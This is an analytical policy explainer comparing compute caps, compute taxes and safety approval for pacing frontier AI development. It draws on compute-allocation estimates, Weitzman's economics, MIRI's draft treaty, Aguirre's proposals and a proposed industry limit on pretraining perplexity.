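# Limiting frontier AI training through compute: caps, taxes and safety approval compared

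## The three instruments and where AI companies use compute

Companies build AI models by running an enormous number of simple calculations on specialised chips. The computing power this takes is called compute. Engineers measure it in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers). FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. The most capable models at any time are called frontier models, and the few companies that make them have increased their compute several-fold each year. A government that wants to slow or steer frontier AI can therefore try to do so by targeting this physical input.

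A government can limit how much compute a developer uses, tax the compute, or forbid an activity until the developer has shown that it is safe. Any of these rules can apply to chips, to research, to the training of the final model or to customers' use of it, so two proposals to "limit compute" can have very different effects. Advocates of deliberately delaying AI development call this pacing, and they now include people who run AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Within days the company published measurements meant to help (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

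### From the chip factory to the customer

Nvidia designs the chips that most developers use, while Google designs its own TPUs and Amazon its own Trainium chips. The designers hire a fabricator, usually TSMC of Taiwan, which prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. A rule applied to chip design or manufacturing therefore needs the cooperation of very few firms in very few countries.

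The finished chips go into data centres, where the company that owns them may not be the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks AI's inputs. They rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory belong to parent companies that own very large numbers of chips, and outsiders can only guess what share each laboratory gets.

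Rental arrangements have also become more complicated. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the prospectus that Anthropic published before its stock-market listing. The company rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, and has begun leasing data centres that partners will equip and manage for it. Its software runs across four families of chips. A regulator who wanted to know how much compute Anthropic used last month would have to add up the records of several providers and convert every kind of chip to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The providers are also useful to a regulator, because a cloud company can cut off a customer.

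Developers choose how to divide their chips among research, final training runs and inference. Research compute runs experiments, generates training data and hosts AI agents that do research. The final training run produces the model that the company releases or uses. Inference means running models that already exist. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) splits inference by whom it serves. External inference serves customers, while internal inference covers the company's own coding agents, its evaluations, and the practice attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Much internal inference is therefore also research. Some external inference is too, because developers can train new models on customers' interactions with the current one.

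### Why regulators reach for compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating compute, comparing it with the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and the original owner still has it afterwards. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them, as US export rules already require for some buyers. Officials can count chips and measure the work they do. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. The supply chain also has the bottlenecks just described.

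Sastry and colleagues also list problems with limiting compute. Better algorithms and hardware erode any limit, some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and firms have reasons to evade the limits. Close monitoring threatens privacy and trade secrets, and control over chips concentrates power in whoever holds it.

Their claim that officials can easily measure, report and verify compute holds fairly well for the total amount, but much less well for what the compute is used for. A power meter shows that a hall of chips is busy, but the reading looks much the same whether the chips are serving customers or training a new model. Anthropic, in a passage that Wheatley quotes, called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", but it proposed measuring how compute is allocated, which outsiders can check only with access to the company's records. Anthropic's *Measurements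 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore includes a plan to embed independent evaluators in the company.

### How developers divide their compute

Most people picture a developer spending its compute on training one big model and then on serving it. The best estimates look different. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's research and development compute for 2024 at about $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. They then checked two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed what they spent on R&D compute. The filings do not break out final runs, so Denain and Wu worked backwards from the estimated size of each published model:

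cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s of the chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume a chip that peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on this chip takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. Their error bars are wide because they let utilisation in ordinary training range from roughly 15% to 35% and the hourly price from $1.50 to $3.00. Hailuo 02, a video model of uncertain size, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to about 12%.

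Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after R&D took the larger share the year before. Epoch also estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, but it based this breakdown on press reports and calls it somewhat speculative. Anthropic's own filing has since provided firmer figures. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most going to R&D and, by the company's estimate, less than a third to serving customers.

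| Developer | Period | R&D | Inference | Final runs, as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | more than half | less than half | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about half | about half | no estimate |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | 40% | no estimate |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | most | under a third | no estimate |
| MiniMax | first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% | 22.6% (year to September 2025) |
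| Z.ai | first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | 12.3% (year to June 2025) |

Nearly all of these figures are in dollars. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending. Three companies are also a small sample. Still, the pattern holds across budgets that differ more than twentyfold and in more than one country, and the newer Anthropic figures don't suggest that research is shrinking.

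### What a rule on each layer can reach

Final training runs use a small share of these developers' total compute. That share is R&D's share of the total multiplied by final runs' share of R&D. If OpenAI still gave a tenth of its R&D compute to final runs in 2025, those runs took about 5% of its total compute. The same calculation gives roughly 12% for Z.ai and 18% for MiniMax. A cap on the final run does not limit the other 80 to 95%, and the developer can move whatever compute it saves into experiments, data generation or longer inference.

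A rule on final runs is still useful, because a company that is not allowed to carry out the final run cannot release the model, however many experiments it has done. But the rule misses most of the learning, which happens in those experiments. Denain and Wu note that a competitor that learns which ideas work can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

A rule on research compute would cover the experiments that teach companies how to improve their models. It would have covered about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and well over half of Anthropic's. Dean and Larsen want to separate work that makes models more capable from other R&D, but they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. The distinction matters a lot because safety research, the protected category, is tiny at present. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week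 of July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If a rule limited capabilities research and exempted safety research, a company could escape much of the limit by relabelling a modest share of its experiments as safety work.

Rules on external inference apply to the part of the business that earns revenue. They burden customers such as hospitals and accountants and reduce the money available for the next model, but they don't slow research until that money runs short. In early 2025, such a rule would have affected almost none of Z.ai's compute, because only 5% of it went to inference.

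Rules on chips avoid the classification problem because they apply before anyone decides how the chips will be used. But a uniform limit or tax on AI chips would fall mostly on users other than the leading frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

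### Caps, taxes, approval and thresholds

A hard cap is a legal limit on compute that no developer may exceed, no matter how much it would pay or how strong its safety record is. For example, a law might prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

A progressive compute tax lets a company use as much compute as it likes if it pays the tax, and the rate rises with the amount used. Suppose the first million chip-hours in a year are free, the next nine million are taxed at $1 each, and every further hour is taxed at $5. A university that uses half a million hours owes nothing. A company that uses 12 million owes $9 million on the middle band and $10 million on the top one, for a total of $19 million.

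Under safety approval, an activity can't begin until an authority accepts the evidence that it is safe. A drug manufacturer, for example, runs trials and can sell the medicine only after a regulator has reviewed the results and approved it. For AI, the evidence might be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Approval doesn't set an amount, as a cap does, or a price, as a tax does, so its effect depends on the standard of proof and on who judges the evidence.

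A compute threshold, often confused with a cap, is an amount of compute above which legal duties begin. Developers are allowed to cross it. The EU AI Act, for example, attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold determines which developers are subject to a tax, an approval process or a reporting duty, but does not restrain them by itself.

### Prices against quantities

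The standard economic framework for choosing between a cap and a tax comes from Martin Weitzman's "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974). With perfect information, the choice would not matter, because a regulator who knew every firm's costs could set either the right amount or the tax that leads firms to choose it. The two can lead to different results when the regulator must fix the rule before learning what compliance costs.

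Let the quantity be the compute that firms give up. Giving up a little is cheap and each further unit costs more, so marginal cost rises, with slope c. The first units given up remove the most danger and later ones remove less, so marginal benefit falls, with slope b. The regulator aims at the point where the expected curves cross. Then a surprise moves the whole marginal cost curve up or down by a random amount with variance s². Weitzman's result for the expected advantage of the tax over the cap is

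s²(c − b) / (2c²)

A positive number favours the tax and a negative one the cap.

An example with s² = 4 and c = 2 shows where the formula comes from. The surprise is +2 or −2 with equal chance. If marginal cost turns out 2 higher than expected, firms under a cap still give up the planned amount. Under a tax, they stop where marginal cost equals the tax rate, which with a slope of 2 means giving up one unit less. That unit would have cost 1 more than its value at the tax rate, so the tax saves 1. But as firms give up less, the marginal benefit of restraint rises above the tax rate, which reduces the saving by b/2. The tax's net advantage over the cap is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when b = 1, and 1 − 3 = −2 when b = 6. With a surprise of −2, firms under the tax give up one unit more than planned, and the net results are the same, so these are also the averages that the formula gives.

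Catastrophic risk looks like a case where harm rises steeply with compute. If danger jumps once training passes some scale, a tax set slightly too low would let developers exceed that scale, and the revenue would not make up for the harm. On that reasoning, a cap is clearly better than a tax, and advocates of caps can fairly cite Weitzman in support.

The model fits AI badly in several places, though, and the misfits do not all favor the same instrument. One misfit is that nobody knows where the edge is. If it could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude of compute, the regulator has to average over many possible edges, so the expected benefit of restraint changes only gradually from one level of compute to the next. The curve that enters the formula is therefore flatter than the true one, which weakens the case for a cap.

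Weitzman's simple formula, however, assumes that surprises about cost are uncorrelated with surprises about benefit. In AI they probably go together. If compute proves more productive than expected, giving it up costs more, and the models it would have trained are also more dangerous. Under a tax, firms would then use extra compute when restraint was most valuable. This reduces the tax's advantage by the covariance of the two surprises divided by c.

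The model also covers a single period and assumes smooth curves and small errors, whereas a trained AI system lasts, spreads and helps to build the next one. It treats each firm's cost of restraint as independent of other firms, but in a race that cost depends on whether rivals hold back too. The model's tax has a flat rate. A progressive tax can rise as steeply as the regulator believes the danger does, which gives it some of the cap's protection against overshoot and keeps some of the flat tax's flexibility. With only one firm, a tax schedule that exactly followed the marginal danger would outperform both a cap and a flat tax, but when several firms' risks combine, no schedule based on each firm's own use can follow that danger exactly.

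Safety approval does not appear in Weitzman's formula. Its main attraction is that it produces information that the regulator in his model lacks.

### How much time a cut buys

Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor g each year, and a rule cuts it once by a factor k, after which growth resumes at the old rate. The developer is back where it was after t years, where gᵗ = k. So the delay is

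t = ln(k) / ln(g)

Halving compute at fourfold growth costs ln(2)/ln(4), which is half a year.

| One-off cut | Growth of 2.5× a year | 3× a year | 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| to a half | 0.76 years | 0.63 years | 0.50 years |
| to a tenth | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| to a hundredth | 5.0 years | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |

The right column depends on whose compute the rule restricts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that spending has grown four times a year at Anthropic, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and three times a year at OpenAI. The largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year in older data that Epoch AI collected up to May 2024. World supply has grown more slowly, with the computing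 power of the AI chips sold each quarter increasing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The same proportional cut therefore causes a longer delay when it applies to the world's chips than to one fast-growing company.

These large cuts cause only short delays. A rule that continues to restrict growth causes longer ones. A cap frozen at today's level adds a year of delay every year. A tax that lowered annual growth from fourfold to twofold would double the time needed to reach any given scale, so a sixteenfold increase would take four years instead of two.

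All of this leaves out algorithmic progress, which increases what developers can get from each FLOP. If better algorithms tripled the value of compute every year (an illustrative figure), effective compute would grow twelvefold a year instead of fourfold, and halving compute would set developers back by a little over three months. Whether a compute rule would also slow algorithmic progress is disputed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. It concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically, although the compute needed for innovations that used significant resources doubled each year.

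Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives research compute a bigger role. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have scaled up its experiments to keep pace with its faster researchers, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. One model Tadepalli uses, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. The exponents are guesses, but with these values, halving research compute while labour stays the same slows software progress by about 27%. Barnett's catalogue covers ideas about pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) in models from 2024, before AI agents did much of the research. Research compute probably matters more in the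 newer conditions a law would face than the catalogue suggests, though nobody has measured how much more.

### Enforceability and distortion

Weitzman's formula and the delay arithmetic both take for granted that firms obey. Two practical tests ask what happens when they would rather not.

Enforceability is whether an authority can detect, prove and punish a breach, and each of these can fail separately. Under a cap on the size of a training run, for example, satellite images and electricity bills may reveal a suspiciously large cluster. To prove a breach, the authority must show that the chips were used for one oversized run rather than twenty legal ones, which requires logs that the developer keeps. To punish it, the authority must be able to take away something the developer fears losing, such as its cloud contract, its access to chips or its licence to sell. A fine of $50 million would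 hardly matter to a company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute. If the developer is in another country, the authority may be able to prove a breach but not punish it.

Distortion occurs when firms change their behaviour to avoid a rule while technically complying with it. They can split one run into several, stop just below a threshold, record experiments as customer service, train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or move abroad. Some changes in behaviour are intended, such as companies doing less research when research compute is taxed. The harmful changes do not reduce the danger and make it harder to see, as when a developer moves training from a large data centre that inspectors know about to a dozen rented ones that they don't.

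## A treaty that caps the size of training runs

The simplest hard cap is a ban on training runs above a fixed size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, proposed one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a treaty article by article, with reasons and precedents. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

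The proposers chose a treaty because they expect a halt by one country to fail quickly. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause with China but no enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. Their coalition therefore starts with those two countries and presses all others to join. It would use export controls and sanctions against holdouts and, as a last resort, disrupt a rogue project directly.

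### What the draft bans

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller runs need no permission. The treaty defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches that train many variants of a model.

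The treaty has separate rules for existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them, so no treaty could recall them. People may keep using these models but may not add more than 10²³ FLOP of training. The coalition can also make exceptions, even above the cap, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

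Two further rules protect the cap. Chip clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s must be kept in declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor them. The draft also bans research that would make frontier training more efficient, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models without exceeding the cap.

### Why 10²⁴

MIRI would rather limit a model's capabilities, but these aren't known until the model exists, and a ban may then be too late. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* uses FLOP instead, mainly because developers can estimate it before a training run starts.

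MIRI admits that the size of the cap is a guess. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate training compute to a model's prediction error, don't predict which abilities appear at which level of error. They also hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake hard.

In Weitzman's framework, uncertainty about how much compute would trigger a catastrophe flattens the expected benefit curve, which weakens the case for a cap over a tax. But the curve also gets steeper as the potential loss grows. If the loss is human extinction, even a flattened curve may be steeper than the firms' cost curve. MIRI's preference for a cap therefore depends heavily on how bad it thinks the catastrophe would be.

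MIRI also allowed for a delay of one to two years between publication and the treaty taking effect. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. On that estimate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of the treaty would match one of 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap would limit new models to roughly the level of good open models from 2025.

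The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. It limited the size of warships, and the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large ones.

The cap appears to be far below the current frontier. Developers rarely publish the FLOP behind their newest models, but their spending allows a rough estimate. At Denain and Wu's rate of $22 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, the $500 million or so that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024 would buy about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if ten models had shared that compute equally, each would have used about 23 times the limit, and budgets have grown several-fold since. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

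One premise behind the cap is weaker than it was. MIRI judged that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, so a ban on larger training runs could leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues concede that if existing models could substantially automate AI research, governments would also need to control how people run them, using more invasive measures. METR attributed most of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI, and Tadepalli's correction lowers that share, but not to zero. A treaty signed now would probably need those controls from the start.

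### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on unmonitored clusters is meant to make an illegal run impractically slow. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen of them at 50% utilisation would therefore take about four years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations (10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds).

Scher and colleagues give two years for the same run because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast as 16-bit. Their counting rule uses the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, and a developer can't reduce a run's counted size by using lower-precision numbers.

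| Limit in the draft | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | 14 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (maximum further training of an old model) | 145 days | 72 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (maximum for a new model) | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |

The middle row is a weak spot because someone with sixteen unmonitored chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could exceed the limit on further training of an old model in under three months. The four-year figure applies to models built from scratch, but a rule-breaker has less reason to build one when capable models are free to download.

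Distributed training is the other way to get around the cluster limit. Training usually needs chips that constantly exchange results over very fast links, so companies put them in one building. Engineers can instead have separate groups of chips work independently and merge their results periodically. This is somewhat less efficient but works with slower connections.

The draft covers training runs split among small groups of chips. It counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits a second, or if someone has networked them to work on a task together. A hundred legal-sized groups training one model would count as one cluster and break the rule, but each group would look legal on its own. With 8-bit arithmetic, the hundred groups together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, or two weeks if slow links left the chips idle half the time.

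The chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, which a state or a large company could easily afford but a hobbyist could not. Under the draft, governments need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales, so the chance of noticing someone accumulating 1,600 chips in small lots would depend mostly on how good those efforts were.

### Aguirre's higher limit and how it counts distilled models

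Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an earlier treaty in 2023, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its main provision is also a ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute. Its signatories would negotiate over an enforcement agency afterwards, whereas Scher and colleagues include the agency and its inspectors in their treaty.

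Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, suggests a training cap a thousand times MIRI's. The *Appendixes* to his Keep the Future Human (2025) give example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a model. The second limit is the combined peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. A cluster that sustained that speed would reach the training limit in 116 days.

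Under Aguirre's plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the cap. Companies would register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and an international agency would come later. Clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing.

The most original part of Aguirre's proposal is its accounting, which counts every computation that could have affected the final model, including computation by other models that produced its training data. This matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs and gets much of the large model's ability with less computation. Suppose the large model took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one another 2 × 10²⁶. Each run is legal by itself, but Aguirre assigns the small model 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which exceeds the cap.

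MIRI's definition covers the computation that adjusts a model's own parameters, so a teacher model's compute doesn't appear to count. Because old models stay legal, a developer could use just under 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student model on the outputs of an old model a hundred times larger. The draft treaty relies on inspectors to stop this, since they see the training data and may allow only approved methods of generating it.

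Aguirre's rule closes that gap but is hard to apply. The count includes every earlier model back to the last point where a human made a significant change. Much text on the web now comes from AI systems, so a strict auditor would have to trace other companies' models through billions of documents. The rule also leaves out trial models that people looked at and discarded. This exemption is large because experiments take most of a developer's research budget. MIRI's draft treats a big search over model variants as training and applies the cap to each run in it.

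### Checking a declared run

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer who wants to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first give the coalition's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the site to check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both countries' inspectors must approve in writing before training starts. During the run, the inspectors can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and the technical body can order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

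An inspector can check the size of a run in two independent ways. One starts from the model. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Two of them produce the prediction and roughly four work out how to correct it. A model with 30 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³ FLOP

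which is just under the cap. The other check starts from the hardware. A thousand H100s at 50% utilisation perform 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would finish this run in 21 days. If they stay busy for 60, the developer has some explaining to do.

Most of this could begin with existing methods. Inspectors can read code, compare serial numbers with a register and watch a power meter. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. It is harder to confirm that chips reported as running models for customers aren't training a new one. Scher and colleagues think inspectors need continuous physical access to the machines to do this.

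Chips that could securely report their own use would allow lighter inspections, but none exist that would withstand a determined government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions would be possible within months. They had seen no significant progress in the year after that estimate.

The workload may be a bigger problem than the technology. If a run at the cap costs a million dollars, a run at the approval threshold costs about $10,000, which university groups routinely spend. Each such run would need an American and a Chinese official on the premises, and either could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. The draft permits a list of pre-approved uses, which would help, but an authority would probably still have to raise the approval threshold or accept long queues.

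### Looking for undeclared runs

A government planning to cheat would not file a declaration, so the treaty also has to track the chips. Each country would register its clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Intelligence agencies would look for unregistered clusters. Scher and colleagues think the agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its size and power use, and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

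By these numbers, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be hard to enforce. A thousand H100s at 50% utilisation would reach it in 23 days with 16-bit arithmetic, so a hidden cluster of that size, which agencies might miss, could break the cap every month. The same cluster would need more than 60 years for a run at Aguirre's limit, and a violator who wanted to finish quickly would need something like 100,000 chips.

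MIRI accepts that its cap is much harder to verify than a higher one. It prefers a limit that would prevent the danger if people obeyed it to one that inspectors could enforce reliably but that might still permit a catastrophe. The draft therefore relies on whistleblowers, interviews and surprise inspections to find small hidden clusters.

### Better algorithms wear the cap down

The main objection to any cap on FLOP is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured this trend by fitting curves to years of published results. MIRI uses its estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of three each year.

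The estimated time for the required compute to halve is very uncertain, ranging from 2 to 22 months. At 22 months, efficiency improves about 1.5-fold a year and a cap would hold for a long time. At 2 months, it improves 64-fold a year and a cap would be nearly useless within two years. The same study found that growth in compute had contributed more than algorithms to overall progress, which gives some support to limiting compute.

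Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the required compute about sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who planned for a steady threefold yearly decline would get little warning of the next jump.

Newer evidence favours the faster estimates of algorithmic progress, though nobody has isolated the effect of algorithms. MIRI reports that more recent data show a trend much faster than threefold. In November 2026 OpenAI published the prediction errors of 13 of its models, measured after pretraining, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger runs and better data may explain part of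 that. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

Supporters of caps reply that an authority can lower the limit as algorithms improve, and both MIRI's draft and Aguirre's plan provide for this. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ after two years and to 10²² after a little over four. The cap would then ban some runs that a small laboratory can do in a week or two.

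The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate. The limit would fall from sixteen H100s to one after two and a half years, and the rule would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues reject that outcome as undesirable in itself, and also doubt that anyone could monitor home computers.

The draft's voting rules add a political obstacle. The head of the technical body can lower a cap immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. A country that had secretly found a better algorithm would have a strong reason to refuse.

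Lowering the cap therefore extends the halt by a few years, but a longer one depends on slowing algorithmic progress, which is why the draft restricts research directly. If the restriction cut that progress from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take about eleven years instead of four. Barnett's catalogue of innovations suggests that limits on compute alone would not slow progress this way, since many useful ideas needed little compute.

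The approved list of techniques helps enforce the research ban, because a developer who secretly discovers a better method can't use it in a declared run without revealing it. The list doesn't stop the developer from using the method in a hidden run.

### A limit on perplexity instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting a different quantity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should track how well their models predict text and use that number in shared safety standards. The usual measure is log-perplexity. To compute it, an evaluator gives the model a text it has never seen, notes the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages the result over all N tokens:

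log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

A lower score is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half scores ln(2), or about 0.69, and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models better (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He names no first limit and no start date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has endorsed the proposal. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they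 will be.

There may not be much time to choose one. Cotra and colleagues' trend lines show a recent fall of about 0.156 a year, up from 0.022 before. A drop from 0.80 to 0.70 takes less than eight months at the new rate, compared with four and a half years at the old one.

Better pretraining algorithms weaken a cap on FLOP but not a limit on perplexity. If a new method trains an equally good predictor with a tenth of the FLOP, the FLOP cap becomes ten times weaker. The disadvantage is that the authority can't know a run's final perplexity before the run begins, whereas it can know the FLOP under MIRI's proposal. Developers measure prediction error throughout pretraining, so an inspector with access to a shared test could stop a run as it neared the limit.

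#### Comparing laboratories

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss (the sum of −ln(p)) of 600 for each. If the first company's software splits the passage into 750 tokens and the second's into 900, the first model scores 0.80 and the second 0.67. The second then appears to have passed Pachocki's danger zone, although it is no better at predicting the text. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a naive limit first.

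An evaluator can easily fix this problem by dividing the total by the number of characters instead, as OpenAI staff quickly pointed out. Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI used its own code, which rivals can't see, and Mowshowitz notes that the company calls the sample small. Some critics suspect that newer models score better partly because developers now train them on more code.

Ivanov's results in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* are somewhat reassuring. He computed scores that don't depend on how each company splits text into tokens, and the scores for code, web pages and a miscellaneous mix agreed closely. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think a competent third party could make a common test fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

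#### Gaming the number

A limit on perplexity gives companies an incentive to make their models look less capable than they are. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z. Because −ln(0) is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

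Auditors would catch that trick by reading the training code. They could also give the model a short burst of extra training and see whether its score suddenly improves. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where nobody can say what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and this could incidentally worsen its score on the standard test. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives, provided nobody sabotages it on purpose, but a binding limit gives companies a reason to do that.

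#### What the limit misses

Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, and developers add a lot of ability later. OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its products improved greatly. Ivanov tried to measure this later improvement using 19 downloadable reasoning models released over 18 months. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

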